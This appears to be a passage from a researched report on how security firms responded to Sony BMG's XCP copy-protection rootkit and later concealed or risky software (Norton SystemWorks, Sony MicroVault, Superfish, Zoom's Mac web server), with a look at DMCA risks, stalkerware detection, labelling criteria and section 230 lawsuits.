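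Incapacity is a reasonable explanation for these months but only a partial excuse. Russinovich's RootkitRevealer and F-Secure's BlackLight both found XCP without a signature, and the larger firms could have built or bought something similar. They seem to have judged rootkits a small risk, which was a mistake about priorities and closer to Schneier's "incompetence" than to his "lousy ethics".

A few firms may have stayed silent in October for reasons other than ignorance. On the day Schneier's column appeared, Pierre Vandevenne answered it on the security mailing list funsec. In *Sony DRM Rootkit (again) and questions about its disclosure*, Vandevenne (2005) wrote that as far as he knew some antivirus companies had found XCP independently but "weren't too sure on how to tackle the problem legally". He named none of them and disclosed financial interests on both sides, but his remark agrees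 with Nick FitzGerald's statement on the same list that some people had known for about a week and felt bound to keep quiet. Nothing suggests that firms knew about XCP and stayed silent in the spring and summer.

### Why an honest analyst could hesitate

F-Secure was the firm most likely to condemn XCP immediately. It had an early lead and a working rootkit detector, and Gilliat-Smith complained that it had a "vested interest" in the subject because it sold a tool against rootkits.

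F-Secure's researchers still hesitated, because XCP was copy protection and did not spread viruses or open advertisements. Freedom to Tinker (2005), quoting BusinessWeek's chronology, reports that F-Secure and Sony BMG both dated F-Secure's first full account of the problem to 17 October. In an email that day, F-Secure called XCP a "major security risk". The researchers had spent some of the time since Guarino's email waiting for CDs and taking the software apart, but they also had to decide how to classify it.

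The danger that other people's malware would use the cloak persuaded the firms. That danger is a reason to call XCP a security hole, and security firms treat a hole in a lawful product very differently from malware. They tell the maker privately, wait for a patch and then send users to the maker to get it. With malware, they add detection at once and have no obligation to its author. Treating XCP as a faulty product explains much of what looked suspicious in November. F-Secure was holding its report until an uninstaller was available, and Russinovich published first. Symantec sent customers to Sony BMG's website. Weafer's distinction between malicious code and technology that could be misused rests on the same idea.

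In an online discussion, Dr. Solomon, who wrote a well-known antivirus product that McAfee later bought, pointed out a weakness in this way of thinking. He asked why an antivirus program should detect XCP at all. If the reason is that its sloppy hiding exposes the computer to attack, then the program should also flag an old, unpatched copy of Internet Explorer, which attackers were already exploiting. Seltzer, who reported the question, replied that users mean to have Internet Explorer on their computers, or at least know it is there, whereas XCP got in by subterfuge. His answer depends on whether the computer's owner agreed to the software, not on how dangerous it is, and an analyst who starts with that question has much less reason to hesitate.

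### What the DMCA prohibited

The third explanation is that firms feared breaking the law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, makes it illegal to bypass a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. It also bans "trafficking", which means supplying tools or services that are primarily designed or marketed for bypassing such measures, or that have little other commercial use. This ban extends to tools for bypassing copy controls. MIT Technology Review noted that the law made no exception for harmful copy protection.

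A customer who deleted XCP's drivers might therefore have been circumventing copy protection, and a firm that sent out an update to delete them on millions of PCs might have been trafficking in a circumvention tool. Finding the files and telling the customer about them does not bypass any protection.

Mulligan and Perzanowski doubted that a court would have imposed liability. They had advised Halderman and Felten on this question, so they knew it well but had also argued one side of it. They wrote mainly about researchers, and not all of their reasons apply to a company that sells antivirus software.

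They first argued that circumvention should be illegal only if it is connected to copyright infringement. A federal appeals court had taken this view in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), requiring the plaintiff to show that the tool gave access in a way that infringed copyright or made infringement easier. An academic who studies a disc's security flaws does neither. A security firm would have had more trouble with this defence, because once its product had removed XCP, the customer could copy the disc freely, and Sony BMG could have said that the tool made infringement easier.

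They also doubted that XCP "effectively" controlled access. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), another appeals court held that the ban on access tools does not protect a measure that blocks one means of access but leaves another open. Anyone could play an XCP disc without restriction on a CD player, an Apple computer or a Windows PC with autorun switched off. The makers might have replied that XCP met the statutory test because it worked "in the ordinary course of its operation", meaning on a PC with the usual settings. Mulligan and Perzanowski thought a court would be reluctant to accept this, because it would let a record company dictate how its customers set up their computers. The argument that XCP did not effectively control access was the better defence for a security firm, since it applies to a removal tool as much as to a research paper.

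The DMCA also has an exemption for security testing, in section 1201(j), but its scope was unclear. It covers "accessing a computer" for good-faith testing, and Congress had added it for firewall developers, so it might not extend to copy protection on a music disc. It requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, which an antivirus firm could easily get from its customer, but one court had read it as requiring the copyright holder's permission. Mulligan and Perzanowski considered that reading almost certainly a mistake. The exemption also does not apply to the ban on tools for circumventing copy controls.

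### The cost of being right

Even a firm that expected to win could have good reason to avoid a lawsuit. Mulligan and Perzanowski stress that defending a DMCA case takes enormous resources, even for a defendant with a good legal team and a sound argument. Halderman and Felten spent weeks discussing their liability with outside lawyers and their university's counsel while XCP and MediaMax stayed on people's computers. Felten and his colleagues had already received legal threats over their work on breaking a digital watermark for music in 2000, and SunnComm had threatened Halderman in 2003 over a paper on MediaMax before backing down under public criticism.

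Releasing a removal tool was legally riskier than publishing a paper. Mulligan and Perzanowski thought that anyone who gave ordinary users such a tool would almost certainly face a trafficking claim. Their examples are academics, however, and Symantec and Microsoft could afford lawyers much more easily than two Princeton researchers could. But a large firm would also have distributed its remover to far more people, and it had more money for a plaintiff to seek.

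Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention. In November 2006 the Librarian granted one that Mulligan and Perzanowski's law clinic had requested for Felten and Halderman. It let people circumvent protection on audio CDs if the protection created or exploited security flaws in personal computers, but only to test, investigate or correct those flaws in good faith. A user who removed such software partly to put the songs on an iPod might still have been liable. The exemption covered no other medium and was due to expire in October 2009.

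The exemption also covered only the act of removing dangerous copy protection. A customer could now do this lawfully, but a firm that supplied the necessary tool could still face a claim. Congress had let the Librarian make exceptions to the ban on circumvention but not to the bans on trafficking in circumvention tools. The exemption would have done little for Symantec or McAfee even if it had been in force a year earlier. Mulligan and Perzanowski wanted Congress to widen the permanent exemption for security testing to cover such tools.

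The copyright industry's arguments against the exemption show how unsettled the law was. Its representatives said the ban on circumvention did not apply to CD protection, because the protection controlled copying rather than access. They also said the existing exemption for security testing made a new one unnecessary. The Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, rejected both arguments. She classed the protection as an access control because playing the disc on a computer required particular software, and she found the scope of the testing exemption ambiguous. A company lawyer in November 2005 could not have known which view a court would prefer. Even if a court agreed with the industry, a removal tool might have fallen under the ban on tools for circumventing copy controls.

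### Kaminsky's replies

Dan Kaminsky, who had counted the name servers with traces of XCP, at first seemed to sympathise with the firms. He told MIT Technology Review that fear of the DMCA had led them to disable XCP's dangerous behaviour without removing the program, and told eWeek he didn't know whether "we realistically can stand up to Sony's lawyers". By February he was much harsher. In *Learning from Sony*, an article for the antivirus trade journal Virus Bulletin, Kaminsky (2006) granted that the legal worry had "some merit" but did not accept it as an excuse.

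He pointed out that the DMCA does not forbid a warning. A firm that believed it could not remove XCP could have told the customer so. He drafted a message saying that the product had found software the user might not have consented to, that the law prevented its removal and that the vendor had refused permission. The message gave an address where the user could ask why. Firms could also have asked Sony BMG for permission to remove XCP. Kaminsky thought the company would probably have agreed by late November, when it was trying to repair the damage and could not produce a decent uninstaller. He admitted that firms might have asked and been refused.

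He then imagined a start-up called MP3Solutions, which combines spyware with software that looks for watermarks in music files. The company pays strangers ten dollars for each computer they install the program on, "no questions asked", and they spread it through worms and hijacked PCs. If the law forbids antivirus firms to remove copy protection, they have to leave this program alone too. The example is a good argument against a general ban on removing copy protection, because malware writers could shield their programs by adding a few lines of code. It would have been less reassuring to a firm facing an actual lawsuit, because a judge could easily distinguish Sony BMG from MP3Solutions and might treat Sony BMG more favourably.

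Kaminsky's main argument was about consent, and he thought the danger from hackers was secondary. People who invite a guest into their home still expect the guest to leave when asked, not to hide in a closet and pretend to have gone. If they call the police, they don't expect an argument about the exact terms of the invitation. Similarly, even a user who agreed to XCP by clicking on the licence must be able to withdraw that consent, and Sony BMG had provided no way to do that.

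On this view, hiding software is evidence that its maker lacks users' consent. Sony BMG knew that some customers would want the software gone. It could have given them an uninstaller, but instead it shipped a program that hid the software from them. Kaminsky concluded that a maker who treats unwilling users this way is operating without consent "and you know it, and everyone can tell".

Gilliat-Smith of First 4 Internet gave Tom's Hardware a different explanation for the cloak, saying it put "speed bumps" in the way of people trying to get around the copy protection. Hiding the file that counted copies would be aimed at a customer who wanted to keep the player but cheat on the three-copy limit. But Aries hid the whole package from everyone, including people who only wanted to remove it, and the disc had no uninstaller. A working uninstaller and a clear notice would have made Gilliat-Smith's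 explanation much stronger and Kaminsky's inference that hiding the software meant users hadn't consented much weaker.

Kaminsky also denied that opposing a company over copyright would have been new for the industry. Brain, the first PC virus, came from a computer business in Lahore in 1986, and its programmers put their names, address and telephone numbers in the code. They said they wanted to expose people who copied software illegally. The comparison is a little unfair to the firms of 2005, because Brain copied itself from disk to disk and XCP did not, but it shows that a registered company with a copyright grievance can write malware.

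### After 31 October

After Russinovich published his post, technical inability no longer explained much of the delay. He had described how the cloak worked, and anyone could buy a disc. Firms needed some days to write and test a detection, but their existing kinds of scanner could recognise the files on the disc.

The DMCA helps to explain why most firms left the copy protection in place, although McAfee and Sophos publicly cited the risk of crashes or instability. The law cannot be the whole explanation, because F-Secure and Sophos were European companies and also removed only the cloaking. Computer Associates, an American firm under the same law, announced a tool that would uninstall everything, so a firm could choose to take the legal risk.

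The law does not explain the delay in removing the cloaking either. Sony BMG itself released a patch to remove it within days of Russinovich's post, so it could hardly have sued a security firm for doing the same, even though someone might have argued that Aries was part of the copy protection because it made the rest harder to tamper with. Yet Symantec released its tool only on 11 November, and Microsoft released its signature only on the 17th.

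A simple alert carried even less legal risk. According to MIT Technology Review, some security companies advised people in early November to avoid or return the discs, so Kaminsky exaggerated when he wrote that there was "no response". That advice reached people who followed the news. But McAfee's and Symantec's customers were paying for software to warn them about problems on their own PCs, and for more than a week it gave no warning about the rootkit.

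The looser version of Schneier's charge fits best here. The firms treated XCP as a respectable company's faulty product because of who had made it. Some may have acted out of habit and others to avoid trouble. Kaminsky believed it was "a business decision" and asked why a firm would "anger the giant", but he named no source. Elsewhere in the article he was willing to call the episode a misunderstanding of what customers wanted.

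Microsoft had the clearest motive, but its conduct is still hard to interpret. It left the copy protection alone, which fits Schneier's theory. But it also had reason to dislike a driver that made Windows less stable, and it removed that driver from far more computers than we know any other firm did. Stephen Toulouse of its security response centre told MIT Technology Review that rights holders were entitled to protect their property, and that he wanted studios to listen more to their users.

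Kaminsky thought the firms had misjudged their own interests. Sony was a big company, but antivirus firms had bigger customers, including military sites where XCP had turned up. In his years of working with corporate security policies, he had seen many that required antivirus software on every machine, but none that made an exception for malicious code from a large organisation. He called on every antivirus company to publicly promise to act the next time a media company took control of people's PCs.

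## Did security firms act faster in later cases?

In his column of 17 November 2005, Schneier asked what security firms would do the next time a multinational company took over its customers' computers. Four later cases give a partial answer: a hidden folder in Symantec's Norton SystemWorks (2006), the software for a Sony USB drive (2007), the Superfish advertising program on Lenovo laptops (2015) and a web server that Zoom left behind on Macs (2019). In the two most recent cases, large firms removed the software within two days of the news, whereas McAfee had taken nine days to detect XCP and Microsoft seventeen. But many other firms were still slow, and it took about as long as before for anyone to expose the software.

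### Norton SystemWorks

Symantec's Norton SystemWorks, a package of maintenance tools for Windows, hid users' backups of deleted files to prevent accidental erasure. A driver left the backup folder, NPROTECT, out of the lists that Windows gave to other programs.

For months, users of Russinovich's rootkit detector had been sending him logs that listed a hidden folder called NPROTECT. Many people knew that the folder came from Norton and treated these entries as false positives. After the Sony BMG story died down, Russinovich bought a copy of Norton and tested it, as he described in *Rootkits in Commercial Software* (2006). He could open the folder by typing its full path, and the files he copied into it did not appear in Norton's display of the contents. An attacker could therefore have hidden malware there, and Symantec, the security firm that makes Norton, admitted that virus scans might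 skip the folder, according to *Symantec closes off hiding place for hackers* (Evers, 2006).

Symantec quickly agreed to drop the cloaking. CDRinfo's *Symantec Patches Rootkit Technology Found on Norton SystemWorks* (2006) reported that the company published an advisory and offered an update on 10 January 2006, crediting Russinovich and F-Secure's BlackLight team. eWeek's *Symantec Caught in Norton Rootkit Flap* quoted a spokesman who mentioned the Sony BMG affair and said the company had "re-evaluated the value of hiding" the folder because of attackers' current techniques. Two months earlier, Symantec had called the program that Sony BMG's cloak hid legitimate, so this is good evidence that the events of 2005 changed at least one firm's conduct. But it was an easy test, because Symantec needed nobody's permission and users kept their backups. Russinovich pointed out that Windows protected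 its own System Restore files with access permissions, without any cloak.

Russinovich's definition of a rootkit took no account of the maker's motive, and Symantec objected that people now took the word to imply malicious intent. He agreed to say "rootkit-like" when a maker used cloaking for the customer's benefit. Symantec rated the risk "low", according to SC Magazine's *Symantec owns up to rootkit*. INCIBE's *CVE-2006-0166* (2006), an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, rates it 7.5 out of 10, or "high".

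### Sony's USB drives

Sony Corporation sold the MicroVault USM-F, a USB drive with a fingerprint reader. Its software installed a driver that hid a folder inside the main Windows folder. F-Secure heard about the driver when someone reported that DeepGuard, its behavioural detection product, was warning about it. F-Secure's researchers ordered some of the drives, installed the software on a test machine and ran BlackLight, which listed the hidden files. F-Secure contacted Sony and got no reply. Unlike in 2005, it did not wait for a fix before publishing its findings, which appeared on 27 August 2007 in *Double Whammy! Another Sony Case (And it's Not BioShock)*.

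Two days later, in *Sony's USB Rootkit vs Sony's Music Rootkit* (2007), Hyppönen explained why he thought this case was milder than XCP. Buyers knew they were installing software and could uninstall it in the normal way. The driver did not hide processes or registry entries, and Sony was probably trying to protect the user's fingerprint data from tampering. However, a malware writer could use a single file from Sony's package to hide any folder on any PC. F-Secure had kept quiet about this until McAfee described it publicly.

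McAfee traced the software to a Taiwanese developer, FineArt Technology, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Sony Pleads Innocent in Rootkit Fiasco of Biometric Thumbdrive*. By 4 September Sony had admitted the problem, blamed an outside developer and promised a fix that month, as Cogar (2007) reported in *Sony admits to Microvault rootkit problem*.

Most antivirus scanners still missed the software. Stevens uploaded it repeatedly to VirusTotal, a website that checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines. Few engines recognised it at the end of August, and 13 out of 32 did on 19 November, 84 days after F-Secure's post. One engine labelled it a hacking tool and another a potentially unwanted program. Sophos labelled it "Filesystem Monitor", so a user would not have learned from the label that anything was hiding files.

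The firms did somewhat better than these numbers suggest. F-Secure's engine counted as a miss because VirusTotal ran only its signature scanner, while F-Secure relied on behavioural and rootkit detection. Firms could also reasonably give low priority to an ageing product that F-Secure had trouble finding in Helsinki's shops. But the file that could hide any folder was dangerous even on PCs that had never had a Sony drive plugged in, and a signature for one known file is not hard to write.

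### Superfish

In August 2014 Lenovo began selling laptops in the United States with VisualDiscovery, an advertising program made by Superfish. When a shopper moved the cursor over a product picture, the program showed advertisements for similar products. To do this on encrypted websites, it placed itself between the browser and the site, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Lenovo (United States) Inc*. It installed a root certificate that made browsers trust any certificate Superfish issued. It then replaced each website's certificate with one of its own, which let it read the traffic.

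Every affected laptop used the same private key, protected by the password "komodia", the name of the company that supplied the interception tool. Researchers cracked the password in less than an hour. Anyone with the key could then, for example over coffee shop Wi-Fi, pose as a bank's website to any of these laptops.

Superfish did not use a rootkit. It had no icon or Start menu entry, but users could find it in the Windows list of removable programs, so its behaviour was mostly undisclosed rather than concealed. Uninstalling it left the dangerous certificate in place.

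The FTC's complaint also mentions that Superfish warned Lenovo that antivirus firms might flag or block the Komodia tool, but few of them did for six months. Softpedia's *Some Antivirus Products Detect Superfish Browser Add-On* reports that the security industry had regarded Superfish as merely a potentially unwanted program, and that most products did not detect it. Yet Symantec had labelled Komodia's technology a trojan on 9 December 2014, according to eWeek's *Lenovo Now Acknowledges Superfish Adware Risks* (2015). Symantec may have been more lenient when the same technology came on a Lenovo laptop. Or perhaps its signature did not match Lenovo's version and nobody at Symantec had examined that version.

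In September 2014, a researcher told Lenovo about problems with encrypted websites. Lenovo began installing a safer version of the software in December but did nothing about the laptops it had already sold. Researchers published the flaws on 19 February 2015. Lenovo said that day that it had found no evidence of a security problem, but reversed its position the next day.

Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec all began removing Superfish on 20 February, according to an open letter from Lenovo (2015). BetaNews' *Microsoft reports the progress of its Superfish hunt* dates Microsoft's detection to 19 February. Microsoft labelled Superfish Trojan:Win32/Superfish.A and removed the program itself, whereas in 2005 it had removed XCP's cloaking component and left the copy protection running. F-Secure used the milder label "adware" in *Adware:W32/Superfish*. Microsoft's counts of affected computers fell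 from more than 60,000 to well under 10,000 by 4 March, BetaNews reported.

These firms had Lenovo's cooperation. Lenovo said it was working with McAfee and Microsoft to get the software removed, according to a statement quoted in Windows Central's *Lenovo releases automatic removal tool for Superfish; issues updated statement*. Computerworld's *Microsoft helps out partner Lenovo, deletes Superfish 'crapware' and rogue cert* called antivirus firms "notoriously hesitant" to remove programs that PC makers preinstall, and guessed that either Lenovo had approached Microsoft or Microsoft had asked for Lenovo's approval. Other firms were slower, and 6 of the 57 engines on VirusTotal detected Superfish when Softpedia checked in the days after the news.

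### Zoom's leftover web server

In July 2018 the video-meeting company Zoom added a small web server to users' Macs in an app update. Apple's Safari browser normally asked users before a web page could open the Zoom app, and the server let Zoom bypass that prompt. The server stayed on the Mac after the user deleted the app, and could reinstall the app without asking. The FTC later alleged that Zoom's update notes had not adequately disclosed any of this.

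In March 2019, researcher Jonathan Leitschuh told Zoom that a web page could put a Mac user into a video call with the camera on. 9to5Mac tried his demonstration and was immediately put into a call. Leitschuh went public on 8 July. According to Duo Security, Zoom at first defended its web server on Macs, but then gave in. On 10 July, Apple updated its malware removal tool to delete the server. AppleInsider's *Apple removes Zoom web server in stealth Mac update* says Zoom issued its own emergency patch the day before, but Duo Security says Apple acted before Zoom's patch was ready.

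Zoom could not have solved the problem alone, because many people had deleted the app or forgotten they had it. Apple could reach them, and Zoom said it had helped to test the update. The Eclectic Light Company's *Apple has pushed an update to MRT* (2019) called this the first known use of the tool against a vulnerable product rather than malware. Apple did not publicly label the server. It confirmed the removal to the news site TechCrunch but did not explain it to users directly, which The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2019) criticised. According to Apple's documentation, such removals happen after a restart, and some users reported that the server remained after they installed the update.

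### The response times

The table shows the number of days from the first detailed public report until a firm's product could detect or remove the software. For Computer Associates, the end date is when the firm announced removal.

| Software and date of publication | Response | Days | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCP, 31 October 2005 | F-Secure's BlackLight could already detect it | 0 | Rootkit |
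| | Computer Associates announced a removal tool | 7 | Trojan and spyware |
| | McAfee added detection | 9 | XCP |
| | Symantec released a tool to remove the cloaking | 11 | Security risk |
| | Microsoft released a signature to remove the cloaking | 17 | WinNT/F4IRootkit |
| Norton SystemWorks, 10 January 2006 | Symantec removed its own cloaking | 0 | Rootkit-like |
| Sony MicroVault, 27 August 2007 | F-Secure's behavioural product already warned about it | 0 | Rootkit-like |
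| | 13 of 32 engines on VirusTotal detected it | 84 | Hacking tool, PUP and others |
| Superfish, 19 February 2015 | Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec removed it | 1 | Trojan (Microsoft) |
| Zoom's web server, 8 July 2019 | Apple removed it | 2 | None made public |

Measuring from publication makes every response look faster than it was, because it leaves out the months when the software was already on people's computers. XCP had been on sale in the United States for more than seven months when Russinovich published. Superfish had been on laptops for about six months, and Zoom's server had been on Macs for a year. Independent researchers exposed both Superfish and the Zoom server, and in both cases the maker had known of a problem for months. Of the later cases, only the MicroVault driver came to light because a security product flagged it.

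### What went with a fast response

All five programs had a demonstrable security hole, so the kind of hole may better explain the difference in speed. Superfish exposed people to strangers on the same network, and Zoom's server exposed them to any website they visited. XCP, Norton SystemWorks and the MicroVault software could hide malware, but the malware first had to get onto the computer some other way. The two fast removals were also technically easier, because neither program had a cloak that a scanner had to get past.

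The press was covering both cases in which removal was fast. But XCP had also been in the news for more than a week before McAfee and Symantec acted, so publicity was not enough to bring a fast response in 2005.

The maker's agreement fits the dates better. Lenovo admitted the risk on the day that three large firms removed Superfish, and Zoom had stopped defending its server by the time Apple deleted it. The maker of Norton SystemWorks was itself the security firm. In 2005 Microsoft announced its signature the day after Sony BMG suspended production of the discs. The MicroVault doesn't fit this explanation well, because Sony admitted the problem within about a week and most scanners still missed the software in November. Agreement is also hard to separate from publicity, because the headlines that made Lenovo give in may have been enough to make Microsoft act anyway. Still, no large firm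 in the later cases quickly removed another company's software while the maker was still defending it.

Microsoft and Apple could each act alone on almost every computer that ran their systems, which is how Apple reached people who had forgotten about Zoom. This power does not explain Apple's speed, because Microsoft had the same power over Windows in 2005 and was the last of the large firms to act.

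Four well-known cases are weak evidence of a trend. Publicity probably helped speed up the responses, and the table cannot include software that nobody noticed. Antivirus firms may also have become faster at releasing updates of every kind between 2005 and 2015, which would shorten the intervals even if their attitude to large companies had not changed. However, after Superfish, Microsoft announced that it would remove similar programs from 31 March 2016, according to Threatpost's *Microsoft to Remove Superfish-Like Programs Starting in March* (2015), so that change went beyond a single product.

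### Stalkerware

Tests of stalkerware depend less on famous cases. Stalkerware is commercial software that lets one person secretly monitor another's phone. Testers can run every security product against the same set of apps, including ones that were never in the news, although they can only test apps they know about.

For years Kaspersky flagged apps that could be used for stalking as "not-a-virus", a label it also used for adware. In April 2019 it introduced a Privacy Alert on Android that specifically told users when they had such an app on their phone. The firm credited the media and campaigners such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, with prompting the change. Detections then rose steadily, and Kaspersky (2019) suggested that better detection was one reason. The delay can't be counted in days because there was no single disclosure date, but the response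 was not quick, given how long Kaspersky had used the old label.

In September 2025, AV-Comparatives and the EFF tested 13 Android security products against 17 stalkerware apps (AV-Comparatives, *Stalkerware Test 2025*, 2025). Malwarebytes detected all 17, and Bitdefender, ESET, Kaspersky and McAfee each missed one. Trend Micro detected 59 percent, and Google Play Protect, which comes with most Android phones, detected 53 percent, according to CyberInsider's *Android's default security tool fails to detect most stalkerware apps*.

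The leading products had improved since 2021, when G Data detected everything but the next best detected only 80 to 85 percent. G Data itself fell to 65 percent in 2025. The EFF was not surprised by Google's result, because some stalkerware comes with instructions for switching off Play Protect. This explains only part of the result, since a maker has little reason to give such instructions if Play Protect already misses its app.

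AV-Comparatives also looked at what products do after they detect an app. Removing stalkerware immediately can be the wrong response, because the abuser may notice that the app is gone. AV-Comparatives therefore wants products to notify the phone's user through a secure channel and let them make an informed choice about removal. A generic label makes that difficult because it leaves out that somebody may be watching the phone.

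## What tests and legal risks govern the labelling of lawful companies' software?

A security firm chooses a label based partly on its own published criteria and partly on who might sue. In 2005 Microsoft did not say which of its criteria XCP's rootkit had met. Security firms now publish their criteria, so a company that objects to a label can check whether its software meets them.

The lists grew out of arguments with spyware makers, who insisted that their users had agreed to the software. In 2005 the Anti-Spyware Coalition, a group of security firms and consumer advocates that later supported Kaspersky in court, wrote a definition of spyware and other potentially unwanted technologies. Any program, including a lawful company's, met the definition if people had not properly agreed to it and it affected their computer, privacy or data, or if it weakened their control over these things.

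Microsoft later shortened its own list. Michael Johnson, of the company's malware protection centre, explained in 2013 that Microsoft wanted to protect users without becoming "the Internet-police".

### Microsoft's criteria

Microsoft classes software as malware if it compromises the user's security, and as "unwanted software" if it fails to keep users in control of their device. A potentially unwanted application (PUA) falls into one of a few listed categories, such as advertising software. Microsoft also has a class for vulnerable software, which has flaws that attackers could exploit. Many antivirus firms saw XCP in much the same way in 2005.

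The rules on unwanted software are the most relevant to lawful companies. A program must give prominent notice of what it does and why, show clearly when it is active, and not hide or disguise its presence. It needs permission to install or reinstall anything, and it must not bypass the browser's or operating system's consent prompts. It must also give notice and get consent to store or transmit the user's activities or data, and it should not include a setting that hides this activity. Users must be able to stop the program, withdraw their permission and uninstall it through the standard Windows features. A program may change how someone browses the web only through the extension system that the browser supports.

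Microsoft classifies software that hides from the user differently from software that hides from security products. A program that hides its presence from the user is unwanted software. A program that tries to evade detection by security products, or behaves differently when such a product is running, is "evasion software", a type of potentially unwanted application (PUA). A program that disables a security product is "tampering software", a separate class.

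Microsoft writes that its detections identify "as malware" software that meets its criteria, but also that PUAs aren't malware. Read literally, this oddly gives a harsher label to a program that hides from its user than to one that hides from the antivirus product, and XCP's cloak did both.

### Malwarebytes and F-Secure

Malwarebytes' *PUP Reconsideration Information* lists twelve criteria for potentially unwanted programs, most of them about advertising and sales. They include deceptive advertising, fake installers for well-known software and technical-support scams. Malwarebytes also objects to deceptive or unnecessary changes to system and security settings, and to software that is hard to remove. The list does not specifically mention hiding, but the company sometimes flags questionable programs that don't fit the list. "In other words, we use our judgment," it writes. Malwarebytes'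 *PUP.Optional*, which describes the label, gives installation without the user's consent as another reason for detection.

The list had eight criteria in 2016. One added since then covers the use of exaggerated findings, such as a claim that cookies are harmful, to scare people into buying a product. Malwarebytes had objected to this practice in software from Enigma, a rival that sued it in 2016. A written rule makes such a label easier to defend than a general appeal to judgement does.

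F-Secure classifies files by the actions they can perform. Its products automatically block and remove harmful files. Its types of potentially unwanted application (PUA) include "trackware", which identifies a user or device to a third party, and applications that create a security risk if someone misuses them.

| Subject | Microsoft | Malwarebytes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Prominent notice of behaviour and purpose; no hidden presence | No general duty to disclose, but a ban on deceptive advertising and sales |
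| Consent | Needed before installation and before storing or sending user data | Installation without consent can lead to a PUP label |
| User control | Users can start and stop the software and withdraw permission | No deceptive or unnecessary changes to settings |
| Removal | Through standard Windows features | Difficult removal counts against a program |
| Evading security tools | Evasion makes a program a PUA; disabling a tool is tampering | Not listed, apart from changes to security settings |
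| Reputation | Detections by other trusted security firms count | Mostly negative user feedback counts |

### Does the maker's reputation count?

Neither company exempts well-known makers from its criteria, but both count a bad reputation against a program. Microsoft's PUA categories include "poor industry reputation", which covers software that other trusted security firms already detect. This helps correct detections spread quickly, but it could also spread mistakes. It also gives firms a reason to wait, because the first to flag a program cannot cite another firm's detection.

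Windows warns people who download software it doesn't recognise. Developers sign their files with a digital certificate, and according to Microsoft, a new file can benefit from the good reputation of a certificate its maker has already used. Programs signed with a stricter type of certificate, which required special hardware, could once get a good reputation immediately. Microsoft ended this advantage in 2020, so those certificates now have to build a reputation like any other. An established company can still avoid a warning that a newcomer would trigger, but the warning only identifies the program as unfamiliar and is not an accusation against its maker.

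### Disputing a label

A maker that objects to a Malwarebytes label can email the company and ask it to reconsider. Malwarebytes admits that "sometimes we get it wrong". Microsoft's developer FAQ tells makers to submit the disputed file, wait for a final decision and use a contact form if they still disagree. Each firm decides disputes over its own labels and reserves the right to change its criteria without notice.

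By Enigma's account, the process did not work for it. Its affiliate released a new program, SpyHunter 5, in June 2018, and Malwarebytes began blocking it two months later. The affiliate asked for an explanation and a fresh review. Enigma alleges that Malwarebytes gave no formal explanation and changed nothing, according to a June 2024 order from the Northern District of California, *Enigma Software Group USA LLC v. Malwarebytes Inc*.

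By then the two companies had been fighting for almost two years. In December 2016 Enigma had offered its customers a "Countermeasure", an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products so that Enigma's could run. Malwarebytes responded by blocking Enigma's web addresses with the message "Malicious Website Blocked". It later dropped the block, which Enigma took as an admission that the block had been wrong, though Malwarebytes may have just wanted to calm the dispute.

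### Immunity for blocking

In the United States, a security firm's main protection against such lawsuits is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Congress wanted to help parents keep pornography off their home computers, so it protected companies that supply filters. Under section 230(c)(2)(B), a provider is not liable for giving people "the technical means to restrict access" to objectionable material. The protection covers anything the provider or user considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", and security firms rely on the last two words.

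The first big test was *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009) in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Zango gave people free videos and games if they installed software that showed them advertisements. Kaspersky classified the software as adware. Zango complained that Kaspersky's product disabled Zango's toolbar, repeated its warnings until users gave up, and blocked new installations even after the user had clicked "Allow". Zango said that McAfee, Norton and Webroot warned users about its software but let them ignore the warning.

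Kaspersky won. The immunity applies to an "interactive computer service", and the court held that Kaspersky provided one because its customers' software connected to its update servers. It did not matter whether users could override the block, because a customer who disliked Kaspersky's decisions could uninstall the product and buy another.

The court did not decide whether there were limits on what a firm could call "objectionable", or whether a firm had to act in good faith to get this immunity, because Zango had raised both questions too late. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about abuse. He imagined a web browser that secretly filtered out sites favourable to its maker's competitors. Users who didn't know about the filter would have no reason to switch browsers, so competition would not solve the problem.

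### The exception for rivals

Fisher's worry became the central issue when Enigma sued Malwarebytes. Both companies sold security software, and for eight years neither had flagged the other's products. Malwarebytes changed its PUP criteria in October 2016 and immediately began flagging two of Enigma's programs, SpyHunter and RegHunter. Enigma called the new criteria a pretext for harming a competitor. Enigma had also sued Bleeping Computer, a review website that it said earned commissions from Malwarebytes, and it alleged that Malwarebytes was retaliating for that suit. Malwarebytes replied that Enigma's programs used deceptive tactics to scare people into buying them.

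The trial court dismissed *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* because of section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in 2019 by two votes to one. The majority held that the immunity does not cover blocking "driven by anticompetitive animus". It reasoned that Congress had wanted to encourage filtering tools and a competitive market, and that customers don't expect a security product to block useful software just to hurt a rival. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because the statute contains no such exception. She has the stronger argument from the text, though Fisher's browser example shows why the majority wanted a limit.

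The exception has limits. The majority rejected Enigma's argument that only sexual, violent or similar material could be "objectionable", and suggested that malware and adware could qualify. It also removed a passage from its first opinion that would have stopped firms from considering who made a program. In *Ninth Circuit Doubles Down on Bad Ruling That Undermines Cybersecurity*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2020) welcomed that change because judging a threat by its source is a basic part of security work. An antivirus firm can therefore count a maker's record against its software without losing immunity for that reason alone.

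The court did not explain what "anticompetitive animus" means. Another law professor, Rebecca Tushnet, asked in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (2020) whether such animus requires something like a breach of antitrust law, in which case Malwarebytes' market power would matter. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

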